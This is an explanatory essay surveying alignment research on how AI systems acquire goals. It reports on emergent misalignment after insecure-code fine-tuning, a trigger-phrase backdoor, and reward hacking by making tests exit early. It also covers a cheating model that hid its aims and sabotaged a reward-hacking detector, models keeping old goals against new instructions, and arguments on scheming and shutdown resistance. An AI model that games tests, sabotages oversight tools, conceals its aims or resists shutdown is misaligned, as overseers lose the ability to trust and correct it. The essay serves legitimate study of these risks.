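A language model has learned far more behaviours than a game-playing agent, so a small amount of new training on one subject can change how it behaves on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues described a case of this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they took the finished model and trained it further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them.

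The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for its philosophical thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes said that AI should enslave people. It also sometimes suggested dangerous amounts of medication to users who said they were bored. On eight questions that the team had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6 per cent. After the same training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, gave misaligned answers to the eight selected questions about 5 per cent of the time.

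Betley and colleagues used several controls to find the cause of the misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code for the same requests did not produce it, so fine-tuning on code was not itself the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce it either when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. This second control matters most because the code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. The team also trained a model on data in which the code was insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

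*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, showed that the effect does not depend on code. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each set of answers produced broad misalignment. The misalignment was greater than with insecure code, though the researchers attribute that difference to how they generated the data. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

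Their explanation starts from the model's original training. A network that predicts text has to learn how many kinds of speaker tend to talk. When it is fine-tuned on secretly harmful answers, strengthening a character it already knows, someone who would give harmful answers in general, is easier than learning one new skill at a time. The OpenAI team looked for such a character in the network's activations and found a pattern that was most active on quotations from morally dubious people. Adding this pattern to a normal model made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model improved them. The same explanation fits the computer security class, because a helpful teacher could also have written that code.

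Two groups re-examined the effect in 2026. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* covers four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series. In each family, the researchers compared a model fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned the same way on secure code, using Betley's eight questions with 30 answers to each. Alignment scores fell after insecure training in all four families, so the original result is unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

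However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment shows up much more on some questions than on others, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning can help predict how badly it will answer afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning had changed the activations on training questions and on unrelated ones in fairly similar ways, as one would expect if a single general shift affected both. They tried to avoid this shift by varying the training schedule, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

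Under the persona explanation, much depends on the model's history, and the explanation doesn't predict exactly how often a model will give misaligned answers to any question. The misaligned models gave acceptable answers most of the time, even to questions chosen to reveal misalignment. The OpenAI team found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could restore alignment. Because the change is so easily made and reversed, it looks more like a shift between characters the model can already play than like a new, lasting aim.

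### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper from researchers at Anthropic, studies whether a similar change could start with bad behaviour that a model discovers for itself during training. The behaviour is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. For example, a model might make a testing program exit early with the code for success, so that its work appears to pass tests that never ran.

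The team gave a partly trained model additional text that described such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it started behaving worse in tests of quite different things, although no one had trained it to. When the researchers asked what its goals were, it often reasoned about hiding its real aims before giving a friendly answer. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts, and the detectors it produced were on average only 65 per cent as effective as a normal model's.

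Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The safety training had consisted mainly of conversations, so, as in CoinRun, the same examples fit both the intended goal of behaving well and the narrower goal of behaving well in conversation.

Changing the training prompt worked better. The researchers told the model, in effect, that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. It still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The cheating and its rewards were largely unchanged, but the context in which training reinforced the cheating was different. Rewarding a model for cheating against the user's wishes strengthens whatever would make it cheat users, including any general tendency towards dishonesty, whereas cheating with permission can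 come from simple obedience. Betley's security-class experiment showed the same effect using training examples instead of rewards.

The team supplied descriptions of the tricks and chose tasks where those would work, so the experiment does not measure how likely this is in normal development. But the tasks came from Anthropic's real training, and models find such tricks without help.

### What reward teaches

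In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it is generally a mistake to assume that a system trained by reward will come to want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it chose to skip the pizza and receive the reward.

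Turner argues that reward shapes what an agent cares about without necessarily becoming something it cares about. A reward reinforces the actions that came before it and the computations that produced them, such as those that recognised pizza and steered the agent towards it. An agent that never tried tampering with its reward during training was never reinforced for tampering, even if that would have earned the most reward.

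The sphere-visiting agent's behavior supports Turner's view. The agent could see its rewards, and nothing else in its training concerned the order of the spheres, yet it kept following its partner as its rewards fell. However, Anthropic's model did learn to earn reward without doing the task. Turner has replied that a model that cheats on tests has found an unintended solution, which is different from valuing the reward itself. One could test whether a model values reward by no longer rewarding the cheating. A model that did would stop cheating as soon as it noticed the change, whereas one that had merely formed a habit would continue.

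Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of other methods, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the dispute. MuZero, for example, predicts the rewards of possible moves and searches for a sequence with a high total. But such a system pursues its own prediction of reward. If it had trained on the original CoinRun levels, it might have predicted a reward at the right-hand wall and planned an excellent route there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concludes from cases like this that if a planner's prediction of reward is wrong, improving its model of the world may only make it better at pursuing the wrong thing.

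### Counting the possible goals

If reward does not determine the goal, one might try to estimate which kinds of goals are likely by counting the goals of each kind. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a short online essay, gives the general form of this argument: there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to scheming in a 2023 report. He uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training because it wants to gain power later. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to perform well, such as doing the task or getting a high score. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal would give it a reason to behave well until training is over. So there are more kinds of schemer than of non-schemer that perform well, and other things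 being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith himself put more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention until someone explains why training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. A network that has learned to sort pictures into ten categories could label 1,000 new pictures in $10^{1000}$ ways, all compatible with perfect performance in training. Only one of these labels every picture correctly, and on average they get 100 right. If training picked among them at random, every network would fail on new pictures. Real networks often get most new pictures right, so training does not pick at random.

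Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Schemers get a probability of one half if we count only "schemer" and "non-schemer", but nearly all of the probability if we count every long-term goal separately. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal, separate from its behaviour, that training could select. In their view, people ascribe goals to a system after seeing what it does, much as Dennett suggested.

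One reply is that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent poor generalisation. Someone who counted the possible solutions before those methods existed would have been right to expect poor generalisation, and nobody has yet had as much practice at preventing scheming. Another reply is that the count should weight each solution by how easily training can reach it. Solutions that need less of the network's capacity usually correspond to more settings of its weights, so counting settings instead of behaviours would predict good generalisation on pictures but leave open whether schemers are common.

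These replies can rescue the argument only by changing what it rests on. Once we weight goals by how easily training finds them, their number matters little, and someone has to show that training easily finds scheming. In CoinRun, for example, countless goals would fit the original levels, including "go for the coin unless the sky is purple", but the agent learned to go right. Although that goal was wrong, it was simple enough for people to guess in advance, and a few extra levels were enough to discourage it.

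The argument also assumes that scheming earns as much reward as straightforward good behaviour. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour will serve its plans before doing the task, while a model that simply does the task can skip that reasoning. If the extra reasoning reduces performance at all, training will discourage scheming. The argument also assumes that the model already has long-term goals, which none of the game-playing agents had. Counting goals therefore gives a reason to investigate scheming, but hardly any basis for estimating its probability.

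### Proxies, roles, habits and own goals

A goal is a system's own only if nobody set it and the system pursues it even against instructions. The goals in every experiment in this field seem to meet the first condition. Langosco and colleagues designed their experiment so that the agent would fail, but they didn't choose moving to the right as its goal, and no one at Anthropic rewarded sabotage.

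The second condition is much harder to meet. The CoinRun agent received no instructions, so it could not disobey any. It had learned a proxy, a goal that had always coincided with the intended one in training. The agent that followed a bad guide is a slightly stronger case, since it carried on despite a visible loss of points. But we could predict its actions just by knowing where the guide was going, because it had learned to imitate the guide and was not working towards any outcome of its own.

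Models fine-tuned on insecure code break the rules their developers trained into them across many subjects. The same sort of speaker would give all their bad answers, but the answers don't all promote the same outcome. Praising tyranny, for example, doesn't bring about the same state of the world as recommending an overdose. Assuming a malicious character therefore predicts the answers better than assuming any particular goal, so it is more natural to describe the model as having learned a role. A role can still be dangerous, since a model that plays a saboteur while it has access to real software can do serious damage.

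Anthropic's cheating model comes closest to having its own goal. When researchers asked it for a working detector of reward hacking, it sometimes deliberately gave them a worse one. A weaker detector would help a model that wanted to go on hacking, so the sabotage served an identifiable outcome. But the model attempted this only 12 per cent of the time, and its other misbehaviour did not clearly serve the same end. Repeating the training with a different prompt removed most of the misbehaviour but not the cheating, which suggests that the model had learned a character more than a goal. Better evidence would be a model that steered towards one identifiable outcome in conversation, programming and other work, and kept doing so when its instructions and apparent role changed.

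## Coherence of goals as systems grow more capable

Anthropic's cheating model sabotaged the detector only some of the time. Some writers expect such inconsistency to disappear as systems become more capable. They argue that inconsistent choices waste resources, so a capable system will eventually choose as if it had a single stable set of preferences. A system's coherence is the degree to which its choices fit such a set.

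### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap any of them for one it prefers. It starts with C. It pays £1 to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again and £3 less. A trader who makes this round of offers a hundred times will collect £300, although the agent saw every swap as an improvement.

An agent that looks ahead can escape this version. If it knows that the offers will come in this order and stop when it refuses one, it can work out that accepting A would lead it to pay for C. It prefers B to C, so it buys B and refuses the next offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs more elaborate sequences that exploit even agents with foresight.

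John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s what follows if an agent avoids circles and a few other kinds of inconsistency. Their theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It makes four assumptions:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
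3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then at some probability of getting A and otherwise C, it is indifferent between that gamble and B.
4. Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still prefers L after someone mixes both with the same chance of a third lottery.

For any such agent there is a utility function $u$ such that it prefers L to M exactly when

$$\sum_o L(o)\,u(o) > \sum_o M(o)\,u(o),$$

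where $L(o)$ and $M(o)$ are the probabilities of outcome $o$. In other words, the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Its favourite outcome, A, has utility 1, and its worst, C, has utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a 70 per cent chance of A with C otherwise, then B has utility 0.7. An even chance of A or B is then worth 0.85, so the agent has to prefer it to an 80 per cent chance of A with C otherwise. The theorem does not limit what the agent prefers, and it does not imply that agents become more consistent as they become more capable.

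### From the theorem to a prediction

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system able to alter its own program would remove conflicts among its preferences because they waste resources. It would end up acting as if it maximised a single utility function, however its designers had built it.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives examples of inconsistent choices that waste resources even when no trader exploits them. Suppose, in round figures, that a hospital spends $500,000 to save one patient but refuses other treatments that would save a life for $100,000 each. Moving the money would save five people instead of one. If the hospital wants to save as many lives as possible, this is a mistake by its own standards, and avoiding such mistakes requires putting a consistent price on a life. Yudkowsky expected an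 advanced AI to look coherent to human observers, because a system more intelligent than they are would also notice any waste that was obvious to them.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, who later led the research that included the flight-booking assistant, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that coherence alone does not rule out any behaviour. Let a history $h$ be the complete sequence of what a system observes and does, and define

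$$U(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the system would take}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, because we can choose a function that assigns the highest utility to whatever the system does. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns the highest utility to histories full of twitching. The agent in the money pump might likewise value trading in circles. We call its trades a loss only because we assume that it cares about money and about what it has at the end.

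One reply is to allow only utility functions over outcomes, such as the number of parcels delivered. Coherence then rules out most behaviour, because most behaviour would deliver fewer parcels than possible. But this assumes that the system has goals about outcomes in the world, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. Shah accepted that AI systems might have such goals for other reasons, for example because people find goal-directed systems useful.

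### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned the assumption of completeness in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He pointed out that theorems like the one by von Neumann and Morgenstern show what follows from their assumptions, but not that an agent who violates an assumption must end up worse off by its own standards.

For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in medicine, even when offered a £100 bonus for choosing law. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone who was indifferent between the two careers would choose law for the bonus.

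Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to allow a kind of money pump. Let A+ be A with a small bonus, and suppose the agent has no preference between B and either version of A. It may trade A+ for B and later trade B for A, since it doesn't prefer what it gives up in either trade. It then has A when it could have kept A+. Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. After giving up A+, the agent therefore refuses A and keeps B. The rule never requires it to act against its preferences, because it has none between A and B.

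John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences would often have reason to fill them. For example, an agent might judge options on two scales and accept only changes that lower neither. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it is offered a change that adds 3 on the first scale and subtracts 1 on the second, or the reverse. It would refuse either offer. But if it committed in advance to accepting whichever came, it would expect to gain 1 on each scale. Enough commitments like this would give it complete preferences. The argument assumes that the agent foresees such opportunities and can bind itself to a decision.

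### How far the pressure goes

Even if there is some pressure towards coherence, it may not produce agents as relentless as the argument about danger requires. Grace notes that no physical computer could maximise a utility function exactly, so every real system with a goal only approximates this. If a strict maximiser with a slightly wrong goal does great damage, customers who can't specify their goals perfectly will be better off with a less single-minded system, which gives companies a reason to build one. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

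Grace also doubts that a system trying to correct its own preferences would always make them more coherent. She imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value the two equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer than improvements, but she considers it an empirical question how quickly coherence grows and how much of it is dangerous.

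Training could push systems toward coherent goals in a way that the theorems do not. A system that works on a task for days will meet unforeseen obstacles, and it will finish only if it keeps returning to the same aim. Reinforcement learning that rewards finished work strengthens whatever makes the system return to that aim. This also partly answers Shah's objection, because the reward depends on outcomes, such as a working program, rather than on arbitrary histories. The system does not have to satisfy any theorem exactly, since wasting slightly less effort already brings more reward.

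But this gives more reason to expect consistency within a task than across tasks. If developers train a model on a million jobs with different instructions, the disposition that earns the most reward is to pursue whatever goal the current user sets. Such a model could work single-mindedly on a project for a week and then take it apart with the same focus if a new user asked.

### Choosing between outcomes

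To measure coherence in language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The team repeated the questions, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

They then fitted utilities to the answers. Their statistical model treats the utility of an outcome $x$ as varying around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, it divides the gap between their averages by the spread of that gap:

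$$d=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then $\Phi(d)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$. If $x$'s average utility is one point higher than $y$'s and both variances are 0.25, the language model should choose $x$ 92 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. If a model chose randomly within each pair, its preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility for them more than 60 per cent of the time.

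Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in a meaningful sense, and they found some of the results alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their own preferences had reversed, but they were also more strongly opposed to gaining power through coercion.

### How the question affects the answer

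These rankings hardly changed for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini when the team translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages of software code. Sometimes a model chose "A" whichever option came first. GPT-4o did this with $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret always choosing "A" as a way of expressing indifference when the question has no option for it.

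Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale offered that as the middle option. In a separate test with survey questions, reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries.

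Models differ in how much their preferences shift when a situation is described differently. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options under eight descriptions of the situation. Some models' preference for the long term changed by more than 20 percentage points between descriptions, while others' barely changed.

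GPT-4o's neutral answers do not prove that it is impartial, because training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal whatever else it learned. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure directly. But their result reveals a weakness in the evidence from forced choices, because a slight preference applied consistently produces as few circular choices as a strong one. The low rate of circular choices therefore does not show how strongly a model prefers an outcome, or whether it would do anything to bring it about.

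### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

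Other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry was written for. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries could do better work with different prompts. Entries written after a plea for the model's best effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without the plea, and entries from prompts that called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent.

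Perhaps the models ignored the sponsor's promise because it was so obviously part of an exercise. However, when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries produced with no sponsor in the prompt, so a promised outcome can affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, which suggests that this reaction came from safety training and not from the models' individual rankings. Their results are good evidence that a consistent ranking need not act as a motive, but they don't show that it never affects behaviour. The researchers cite other work in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations.

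### Systematic and random errors

A system that reliably pursues a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to investigate how models fail as they become more capable. They generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

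Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent should heat a room to 20 degrees. If it always heats the room to 23, the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 0, so its incoherence is 0. If it heats the room to 17 half the time and 23 the other half, the bias is 0 and the variance is 9, so its incoherence is 1. An agent that always runs past the coin to the end of a CoinRun level is coherent by this measure, because it makes the same mistake every time.

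The team tested several models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder tasks usually take longer, so the team also compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as successful as shorter ones.

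Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate, one step at a time, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), so their grasp of the goal improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably over many steps. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

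That conclusion depends on more than the share of error that is random. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10. Its incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent, even though both kinds of error fall. Averaging $E$ independent attempts then divides the variance by $E$. The team confirmed this on science questions, but an agent often can't undo its actions and try again.

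The tasks Hägele and colleagues used also had clear right answers. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate, because a more capable model would learn the mistaken objective more precisely. Their experiments do not cover this situation, where one would most expect a harmful goal.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

Long tasks also test whether an agent sticks to the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies in the fund, but the agent also received emails and news articles in favour of another, such as profit. The researchers measured how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with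 its goal. If the share was 80 per cent without the pressure and 60 per cent with it, the drift was 0.2.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, every model drifted. The scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other one, greatly reduced the drift.

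In a harder version, the agent first had to seek profit so that it could reduce emissions later. The team was looking for early signs that a system would permanently adopt a temporary means as a goal in itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying low-emission shares even after 64 rounds of seeking profit. Its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell shares it already had. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

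The agents that drifted may have been copying their own earlier behaviour rather than learning to value profit. Replacing the first phase with filler text of the same length caused little drift. When the agent's earlier replies were replaced with nonsense sentences, more of these sentences caused more drift, which is unlikely to reflect a newly learned value. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most correlations were not statistically significant.

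*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2025 under the same pressure. Unlike GPT-4o mini, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, many continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the experiment.

Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. This goal conflicted with their current instructions, but it came from an earlier instruction rather than from the models themselves.

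### Why the results seem to conflict

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' choices became more consistent with scale, while Hägele and colleagues found that errors on the hardest tasks tended to become less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices answered with a single letter and fitted utilities that average over many answers, so an occasional lapse barely affects the ranking. Hägele and colleagues measured the lapses themselves, in attempts that often involved long reasoning or many actions. A model could therefore rank 500 outcomes almost without contradiction and still fail in a different way each time it tries to repair the same program.

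In the drift experiments, people give the model its goal in the instructions. If developers train models to follow instructions more reliably, drift will fall whether or not the models have lasting preferences of their own. An agent with low drift can also make frequent random errors. For example, it can buy low-emission shares every quarter and still choose badly among them.

None of these measurements directly tests whether models keep a goal that nobody assigned them throughout a long task. Zhou and Ackerman come close by checking whether a model's own ranking affects its work, but their tasks were short, and the model could promote an outcome only by writing well. Arike and colleagues recommend studying drift in goals that models acquire through training. Resisting drift would make an agent with the right goal more useful, but Menon and colleagues warn that it could also make an agent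 with the wrong goal harder to correct and better able to sustain a deception.

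## From pursuing a task to seeking survival and resources

An agent that sticks to its goal may still be harmless if the goal is small and there are few ways to pursue it. The last step of the claim is that such an agent would also protect itself and gather resources, almost whatever its goal was. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* begins with a chess-playing robot. He argued that without special precautions the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because these actions would help it play chess.

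### The same means for many ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it widely known. He lists five means that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. A robot sent to fetch coffee will not deliver it if someone switches it off on the way. If the robot can predict this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without the fear of death that evolution gave animals. In video games, avoiding death helps both an agent rewarded for finishing the game and one rewarded only for seeing new things.

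Bostrom added a second thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. If both are true, we may be able to predict that a very intelligent system will seek survival and resources even if we can't predict its other goals. He concluded that catastrophe for humanity is the default outcome of creating such a system.

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take years and would probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop new technology first. Bostrom's prediction is about what a system will pursue, so whether it holds depends on how much time and effort each means requires and on the alternatives.

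In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that survival could serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Anyone who predicts that the agent will resist shutdown therefore has to say what its other goals are and how much each one matters to it. How strongly an agent desires power also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries.

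### A theorem about shutdown

These objections raise the question of how many goals would favour survival. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered it with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Alex Turner, the lead researcher, later argued that systems trained by reward need not want reward.

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads only to the outcome "off", or stay on and later choose between outcomes A and B. Suppose also that we know nothing about its goal, so each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. Two thirds of possible goals then favour staying on, because the agent can reach A or B only if it stays on. With $k$ outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the share is $k/(k+1)$, or 90 per cent when $k$ is nine.

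Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they calculate how well an agent could do from a given state under each possible reward function, then take the average:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward the best possible policy would collect starting from $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in that state and can't affect the reward for being there. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

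Suppose the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off has no choice, so it gets 0.5 on average. An agent that is on can choose the better of two rewards, so it gets 0.67 on average. Staying on therefore gives it more power and is also the best choice for most goals. But Turner and colleagues found environments in which avoiding the states that give an agent more power is better for most goals.

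The general proof starts with any reward function that makes "off" the best outcome. Swapping the rewards for "off" and A produces a reward function that makes staying on best. Each goal that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with a goal that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown cannot be in the majority among all the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to different outcomes. The argument works for larger worlds if the agent can never leave the off state and staying on gives it access to several other lasting outcomes. It also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, since an agent interested only in the next moment has little use for later options.

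Turner and colleagues apply this to *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game freezes permanently, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping the ghost, including those unrelated to the game's real score. The researchers conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

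### Which goals are likely

The figure of two thirds depends on giving all six rankings the same weight. Suppose instead that training makes each ranking with "off" at the top nine times as likely as each of the others. The two rankings that favour shutdown then have a total weight of 18, and the other four have a total weight of 4. The agent now accepts shutdown 82 per cent of the time, even though its options are the same as before. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they think it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

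Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) brought training into the argument. They assumed that a trained agent behaves correctly in every situation it met in training, and that all reward functions consistent with this behaviour are equally likely. If the agent then faces shutdown in a completely new situation, the same exchange of rewards shows that it will probably resist. Thorstad objects that training in some situations affects behaviour in others. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away, but the number of alternatives doesn't make walking away unlikely, because the person has already learned not to steal. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour requests to stop will probably honour them in unfamiliar situations. The same objection applies to the counting argument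 for scheming.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and finds that this supports little of Bostrom's list. For a single decision between two acts, with no later choices, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one act as the other. He finds only three biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. The effect can be small. In one example, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This bias gives no clear reason to seek technology or greater intelligence, whose results are hard to predict.

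The second bias, towards keeping one's desires, does support part of Bostrom's list. Imagine an agent that can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. If the agent also cares about whether its desires change, there are three possible outcomes. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two of them, so the chance that it will keep them is again two thirds. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), disputes the principle behind this and argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If rationality only requires agents to take the means to the goals they have, an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has.

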